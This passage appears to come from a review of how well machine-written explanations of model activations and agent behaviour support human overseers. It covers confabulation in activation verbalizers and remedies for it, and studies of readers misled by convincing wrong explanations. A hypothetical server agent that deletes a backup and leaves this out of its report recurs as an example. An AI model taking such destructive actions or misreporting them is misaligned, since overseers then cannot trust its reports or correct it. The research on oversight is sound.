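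The test favoured the autoencoder because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and the comparison used the real activation, which a human overseer can't interpret. But the test also made the doubtful assumption that the verbalizer's original explanation was true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Gert Lek and colleagues report that 92.6% of the checkable claims from a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. If the user had asked about patents, changing "trademark" to "copyright" would only replace one false claim with another, and neither should score higher. Such pairs would pull the result towards 50%, so the score may perform better when the original claim is true.

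All the rivals were about the content of the conversation, which an overseer can check by reading it. The test didn't cover claims about what the model intended.

### Three remedies

Researchers have tried changing the score, the verbalizer's input and the target model itself. Lek and colleagues reward explanations that distinguish between whole distributions of activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give the verbalizer activations from several layers and positions, and add brief training against false claims. Dingeto trains the target model so that a probe can always read certain content from its activations.

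| Remedy | Unsupported claims | Omissions | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing distributions (Lek and colleagues) | fewer, but still most claims | no clear change | more complicated training |
| Several layers and positions (Bazzani and Mossing) | fewer with a separate reward for true claims | fewer for some kinds of information | the separate reward makes text vague if used too long |
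| Keeping chosen content readable (Dingeto) | fewer about the chosen content | fewer about the chosen content | someone must choose the content and train the target model |

### Distinguishing distributions of activations

An ordinary reconstructor returns a single activation for each explanation. If several activations fit the text, the best one to return depends only on their average. Lek and colleagues show that an explanation can therefore contain useful information that does not improve its score.

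Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities. But if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 if the activation is (1, 0) and 4 if it is (−1, 0), an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for a true and informative statement.

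Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the text to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), the original could easily have been (1, 0) or (0, 1). The word "horizontal" now rules out (0, 1) and reduces the error. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its text helps remove noise across a range of noise levels.

Lek and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders and Flow-NLA on three models and used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to judge the explanations. Each cell lists the ordinary autoencoder's result first.

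| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Score for predicting the model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 74.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 82.4 → 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 73.6 → 69.6 |

The last column, out of 100, shows how well the judge could predict from the explanation alone whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. These values fell for two models and rose for one, while accuracy at classifying the source text changed by less than a point for all three. The new score therefore reduced unsupported claims but had no clear effect on omissions, although the horizontal example is about information that the old score gave no reason to include.

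Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward measures how well the text predicts the activation, so false but informative wording can still score well. Flow-NLA mainly prevented false claims from becoming more common during training. Lek and colleagues caution that the runs differed in other technical ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

The extra complexity caused problems. An early version of the reward, which compared the activation with samples from the reconstructor, made those samples too similar to one another. Lek and colleagues replaced that version and scored explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors to keep the reward stable.

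### Reading more layers and positions

A verbalizer that reads only one layer can miss information held at another, as happened in Anthropic's auditing game. In their work with Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer the activations from layers 8 to 35 together, along with a weighted blend of activations from earlier positions in the text. The reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24.

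Using more layers helped the verbalizer reveal secret words and artificially injected concepts that were easier to read from earlier layers. The blend of positions helped it identify when a book was written. Neither change helped it estimate a blogger's age or determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about either, in which case a better verbalizer would not help.

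Giving the verbalizer extra positions can also lead it to copy more of the text. When it received 12 neighbouring activations directly, without blending, its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Such quotations help the reconstructor, but an overseer learns nothing from them that she couldn't read in the original.

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the source text and several possible continuations. They gave the verbalizer an extra reward for specific, correct claims and a penalty for false ones, but only for 50 rounds after the usual 500. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the verbalizer detected fewer injected concepts.

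Applying the reward throughout training made the explanations vague. For a passage announcing a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the reward throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting". That verbalizer made fewer false claims partly by leaving out details. Applying the reward for a shorter time raised the judge's vagueness rating only from 3.2 to 3.6.

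Claude couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalized them. The extra training therefore put no direct pressure on the claims an overseer is least able to verify.

Training for longer can make omissions worse. During the first 100 rounds, the verbalizers got better at naming the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer. They then got worse at both, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizers may have replaced this information with details that were more useful to the reconstructor.

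### Training the target model

Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the activations instead of the way a verbalizer reads them. While the target model learns to predict text, small linear classifiers learn to read chosen content from its activations. The target model trains to reduce

total loss = text prediction loss + w × content reading loss

where w sets the weight of the second goal. This gives the model a reason to keep the chosen content easy to read. Dingeto then discards the classifiers and fits new probes, to check that the result doesn't depend on a private arrangement between the classifiers and the model.

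In the artificial stories, new probes recovered the chosen content perfectly, and newly trained verbalizers stated it correctly almost every time. No private codes appeared in the five runs. The method increased the text prediction loss by only 0.001 nats.

The results were less complete for Pythia-160M, where the chosen content was the presence of 64 common words in the preceding text.

| Measure | Ordinary model | RECAP |
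|---|---|---|
| Reported words that were in the text | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the text that the verbalizer reported | 7% | 29% |
| Probe's ability to rank true claims above false ones (AUC) | 0.823 | 0.965 |

RECAP reduced both unsupported claims and omissions about the chosen words. But more than half of the words the verbalizer reported were still false, and it missed about 70% of the words that were present. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth did not eliminate these errors. The probe was more reliable than the verbalizer's text, so an overseer would do better to check the text against the probe.

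Dingeto also tested the probe against false claims chosen to exploit the reconstruction score, replacing a true word in each explanation with whichever false word kept the score highest. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would have caused. The RECAP probe still separated true claims from these false ones with an AUC of 0.952, whereas a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

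For 64 words, the model's loss rose by an estimated 0.010 nats, or about 1% in perplexity (the model's average uncertainty about the next token). The estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or about 15% to 22% in perplexity. Developers would also have to keep training for the extra goal. When Dingeto continued training the model without it, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Including the goal at every tenth step preserved much of the improvement.

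Readable content may still have little effect on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the chosen content in the activations, the model's output barely changed.

RECAP gave the probe no advantage on words outside the chosen list. The developers of the server agent could include "deletes a backup" in the list, but they would have to think of that danger before training, and a probe could then detect it without a verbalizer. The main reason to use a verbalizer is to find problems that nobody thought to list, and RECAP does not make the verbalizer's reports of those problems more reliable.

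## How readers understand and use generated reports

A report that accurately describes its signal may still not help the reader act well. Researchers measure four outcomes in studies with readers, and often treat one as evidence of another.

| Outcome | Usual measure | Example from the server clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings, or a choice between two texts | The overseer finds the report clear |
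| Trust | Stated confidence, or how often readers follow the text | She approves the clean-up without opening the log |
| Prediction | Guesses about what the system will do in a new case | She correctly expects the agent to spare a small backup |
| Decision | Comparison with the right action | She orders a new backup before anyone needs one |

These outcomes can conflict. Reiter notes in *NLG Evaluation* that staff in the neonatal experiment made their best decisions with human-written text but preferred the graphs. Viewers of the *Frogger* videos gave good ratings to explanations, although nobody had tested whether those explanations matched an agent's reasons.

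Changing what people do is also harder than getting good ratings. Reiter describes a trial of STOP, a program that wrote letters tailored to individual smokers. Researchers sent each of 2,553 smokers a tailored letter, a standard letter or a short thank-you note. Six months later, 3.5% of those sent a tailored letter had stopped smoking, compared with 4.4% of those sent the standard letter and 2.6% of those sent the note. The tailored-letter group contained more heavy smokers, who find it harder to stop, but the trial still gave no evidence that tailoring helped.

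### What forecasters meant by "by evening"

Readers can misunderstand a report even if its writer chose every word carefully. The SumTime project at the University of Aberdeen studied this problem in more than 1,000 weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs. Five meteorologists had written the forecasts from a computer simulation that gave the wind at three-hour intervals. They rarely gave clock times, so the researchers worked out what each time phrase meant by matching the text to the data.

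Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, give an example. A forecast described a south-southwesterly wind of 10–14 knots "by midday" and a southwesterly wind of 24–28 knots "by evening". The simulation gave these values:

| Time | Direction | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | south-southwest | 12 |
| 15:00 | south-southwest | 18 |
| 18:00 | south-southwest | 22 |
| 21:00 | south-southwest | 24 |
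| Midnight | southwest | 26 |

The first row that fits the "by evening" description is midnight, so the forecaster probably meant that time. Reiter and Sripada applied an improved version of this method to 2,539 phrases in *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases*. On phrases with an obvious meaning, such as "by midnight", it found the expected time in 86% of cases. The next table shows how often each forecaster used "by evening" for the three most common times.

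| Forecaster | 18:00 | 21:00 | Midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 13 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 80 |
| 4 | 27 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 13 | 11 | 14 |

Errors in matching can't explain differences this large. Forecasters 1 and 4 usually meant 18:00, forecaster 3 nearly always meant midnight, and forecaster 5 had no consistent meaning. The season made no detectable difference. The forecasters differed less on other phrases, and those who regularly used "by midday" all mainly meant 12:00.

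Readers also disagreed about the phrase "by evening". In Arria's *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, Reiter recalls that some people took it to mean 18:00, others 21:00 and others midnight, while a few thought it depended on sunset or mealtimes. The researchers worried that if a forecast of heavy winds "by evening" meant 18:00, a crew who understood it as midnight might plan to unload a supply boat at 21:00. The crew would then be working in dangerous winds, even though the forecast was true in the forecaster's sense.

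The meaning of everyday phrases can be just as uncertain. Reiter and Sripada asked 21 university staff and postgraduates which of several people "knows Java", a programming language. Everyone excluded a person who could not program in Java and included one who could write complex programs. But only 13 included someone who could use loops and arrays but could only write programs with a single class (a basic unit of Java code). Reports on AI systems often use words at least as vague. Two overseers who read that a model "suspects" it is being tested may disagree about whether it has reached a conclusion or only noticed something odd.

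### Why readers preferred the computer's wording

A program can use each phrase in the same sense every time. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005) built a forecast generator with consistent rules for turning data into words. It avoided words that only a few forecasters used or that people interpreted differently.

More than 70 regular readers of marine forecasts then compared texts for five sets of weather data. Some comparisons set the program's text against a forecaster's. Others used a hybrid, which expressed the forecaster's choice of content in the program's wording. Reiter's slides give the results:

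| Comparison | Question | Chose program or hybrid | Chose human text | No difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and human | More appropriate? | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.021 |
| Program and human | More accurate? | 51% | 33% | 15% | 0.011 |
| Program and human | Easier to read? | 41% | 36% | 23% | over 0.1 |
| Hybrid and human | More appropriate? | 38% | 28% | 34% | over 0.1 |
| Hybrid and human | More accurate? | 45% | 36% | 19% | over 0.1 |
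| Hybrid and human | Easier to read? | 51% | 17% | 33% | under 0.0001 |

The hybrid text gives the best evidence about wording because it took its content from the human text. Readers who found it easier to read outnumbered those who found it harder by three to one. The program's complete text was not clearly easier to read, perhaps because the program chose less helpful content than the forecasters did.

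Reiter does not count the accuracy result as significant, although its p-value is 0.011. Before the experiment, the researchers had chosen two hypotheses to test: that the program's text was more appropriate, and that the hybrid was easier to read. Checking many other comparisons afterwards will probably turn up a low p-value by chance. The experiment also measured only readers' opinions of the texts, not whether crews who used them planned their work better.

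A word-overlap score would penalise a program for writing "by midnight" where a forecaster wrote "by late evening", although readers seem to find "by midnight" less ambiguous.

Reiter and Sripada think regular readers could learn a program's vocabulary if it never changes. Someone who reads only one report has no chance to learn it, so the program should use words that nearly everyone understands the same way. It can also add redundant detail. If people might disagree about which of two books is red, "the thin red book" is safer than "the red book". A template pipeline can guarantee consistent wording, whereas a network trained on forecasts written by five people would probably learn a mixture of their habits.

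### Putting probabilities into words

Readers also interpret words for probability differently. Reiter describes research by the psychologist Dianne Berry on medicine leaflets. European guidance recommends calling a side effect "common" if it affects 1–10% of patients, but many of Berry's participants took the word to mean about 50%. A patient who makes this mistake might refuse a useful drug.

Some readers misunderstand risks even when they are given as numbers. In *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) cite a German and American study in which about 30% of participants could not identify the largest risk among 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

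Gkatzia and colleagues tested two template systems for weather forecasts. One used phrases recommended by the World Meteorological Organization, including these:

| Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 70–89% | "likely" |
| 55–69% | "probable - more likely than not" |
| 45–54% | "equally likely as not" |
| 30–44% | "possible - less likely than not" |
| 10–29% | "unlikely" |

Any scale like this loses information. Probabilities of 70% and 89% get the same word, while 29% and 30% get different ones. The second system imitated broadcast forecasters and described the weather instead of the probability. For sunny intervals with a 30% chance of rain, it wrote "Mainly dry with sunny spells", which leaves out the chance of rain.

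The researchers compared the texts with graphs in an online game played by 442 adults recruited through social media. In each of four rounds, players sent an ice-cream seller to one of two places, then chose the three shifts out of four that they thought were least likely to have rain. They also stated their confidence in each choice. The game then used the forecast probabilities to decide at random whether it rained. Confident players won more money when right and lost more when wrong.

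| Format | Average score, all players | Average score, women | Average confidence, all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 81.15 | 60.83 | 78.5% |
| Text | 101.33 | 113.86 | 66.0% |
| Graphs and text | 117.51 | 118.41 | 83.7% |

Players scored about 25% higher on average with text alone than with graphs alone. They scored about 45% higher with text and graphs together than with graphs alone (p = 0.03), but the difference between text alone and the combination was not significant. Players who saw only text were the least confident, yet they outscored those who saw only graphs, so confidence was a poor guide to which format helped most.

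The improvement came mainly from women, whose average score was 87% higher with text than with graphs. Men did about equally well in every format. The evidence for this difference is mixed. The 2016 paper reports that gender did not predict scores overall, but a longer account by Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser, *Data-to-Text Generation Improves Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, lists gender among the predictors. The score also combined players' choices with their confidence, so some of the gain may have come from players judging their confidence better rather than choosing better places and shifts.

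Players' scores did not differ significantly between the official probability phrases and descriptions such as "sunny spells". However, native English speakers scored significantly higher than other players with the probability phrases, a gap that did not appear with the descriptions. Gkatzia and colleagues therefore recommend describing specific kinds of weather instead of using words for uncertainty. This may suit an ice-cream seller, who loses little if it rains, but an agent's overseer would need to know if there were a 30% chance that the agent had deleted the wrong file.

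### Convincing explanations that were wrong

The weather texts came from fixed rules, so the main danger was that readers would misunderstand them. A language model can also give readers a false answer with a persuasive argument for it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested how people respond to such explanations. They asked 80 crowd workers to each judge whether 20 difficult claims were true.

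The workers were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claim. The other four also saw, respectively, ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT, both, or two ChatGPT explanations that argued for opposite answers. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, based its explanations on the same passages. When it wrote a single explanation, its verdict was right 78% of the time.

People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw passages and 74% for those who saw an explanation. Reading the explanation took about 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 for the passages. However, the 74% is an average, and people's accuracy differed greatly between claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and those it got wrong.

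| Material shown with the claim | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw no evidence. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

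People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Readers don't have this clue when a false explanation is consistent.

The figures in the table give a rough idea of when explanations would beat passages. If a is the share of claims that the language model judges correctly, then

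accuracy with explanations = 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)

accuracy with passages = 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

Readers would be equally accurate with explanations and passages if the model were right about 70% of the time. If a better model were right 95% of the time and people responded in the same way, they would be right about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would still accept most of the wrong explanations, which is a serious problem for an overseer whose main job is to catch rare mistakes.

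GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and people may have become more cautious since 2023. But the large 2026 experiment on persuasive and narrative explanations also found no meaningful improvement in decisions, so researchers still need to test how readers use even well-written reports.

### Showing the source beside the text

An obvious safeguard is to show readers the evidence as well as the explanation. Si and colleagues gave one group both the passages and an explanation that cited them. These readers took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than those who had only the passages, and most said they based their judgement on the passages.

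The explanation still seemed to influence people who saw it alongside the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. According to the paper's introduction, adding passages significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but in the detailed results, accuracy rose only from 35% to 43%, which was not significant (p = 0.15).

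Si and colleagues conclude that the combination offered no benefit over passages alone, but with 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest one. When ChatGPT was right, people with both sources did somewhat better than those with only passages, although this difference also fell short of significance (p = 0.07). The result does show that readers don't always use evidence on the same screen to correct the text.

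Showing readers opposing explanations raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been wrong. But it lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% in the other cases, because ChatGPT could also generate convincing explanations for the wrong side. One explanation supported a false claim by listing a baseball manager as third in the all-time rankings instead of fifth.

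### Predicting a model's next answer

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict how it will respond to a new question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to test explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct.

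Similarly, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered "no".

To measure how often this happened, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation. People then inferred the model's answer to each question, or marked the question as one that the explanation did not settle. The score was

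prediction accuracy = inferred answers that match the model's ÷ all inferred answers

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, accuracy was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. As a check, the researchers made models defend the answer they had rejected. Accuracy fell from 83% to 38%, so the test could detect a very bad explanation.

Plausibility was almost unrelated to prediction accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.02. Disagreement among raters can't fully explain this, since their plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that training a model to give explanations people approve of may not help anyone predict its behaviour.

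In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. An earlier study had not measured how well people could predict the answers without an explanation.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
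| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, perhaps partly because people were looking at the question a second time. The result is still a warning that overseers may feel they understand a system long before they can predict its behavior.

The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, the volunteers remained unsure. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

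### When language models stand in for readers

Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to two language models, which benefited far more from the explanations than people did. Average accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker model and about 15 for the stronger one, compared with two for people.

The comparison isn't exact, because the language models predicted the answers of three models and seem to have lost marks when they declined to guess. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker of the predicting models scored 40.5% without explanations, though guessing would give about 50%. Some of its gain with explanations may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language models' predictions matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

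This gap matters because other recent studies use language models as readers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped a predictor model anticipate the answers of every model tested, and that models' explanations of themselves contained information that an outside model could not supply. These results are encouraging about the content of the explanations, but they don't show that a person could use it.

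*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared template sentences with more fluent text. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an attribution method identified the part of the passage that most influenced each answer. The template explanation quoted the most influential sentence, while GPT-4o-mini wrote one concise sentence from the same kind of evidence. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

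| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Fluent rewrite of the evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The template helped much more than the fluent rewrite. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. The rewrite may have lost details when it shortened the evidence. If so, the missing details caused the difference, rather than the fluency.

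The models' written reasoning helped most, but much of the benefit wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from help with the passage and questions. An overseer reading an agent's explanation could similarly learn much more about the task than about the agent.

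### Reports on agents and activations

An agent's behaviour is harder to predict than a yes-or-no answer because an agent can do the same task in many ways. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) discusses this problem for summaries. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, readers can expect its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony to mention the ceremony, but they can't predict the exact wording. For the server agent, a reasonable test would be whether the overseer can predict that it will delete a backup, even if she can't predict every command.

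The fact-checking results suggest that giving her the agent's log with the report would help only if she read the log carefully, which would take the time the report was meant to save. Citations would let her check individual claims more quickly. But if the report never mentions the deleted backup, no citation will lead her to it. Si and colleagues' participants had an easier task because they always had a specific claim to judge.

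An experiment on this problem could give people the log, the report or both, and include some runs in which the report omits a harmful action. Researchers would need to count approvals of harmful runs separately from approvals of safe ones. Otherwise, high average accuracy could hide the failure seen in the fact-checking study, where people did very well with correct explanations and badly with wrong ones.

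An overseer can't read activations herself. At best, she can compare the report with the text the model was processing, a probe's result or the model's later behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues mostly scored their oracles against known answers, and the auditors in Anthropic's hidden-motive game were language models. Neither experiment measured whether people make better decisions with activation reports. The auditors' higher success rate is weak evidence that people would benefit too, because the language models gained much more from explanations than Hong and Roth's volunteers did.
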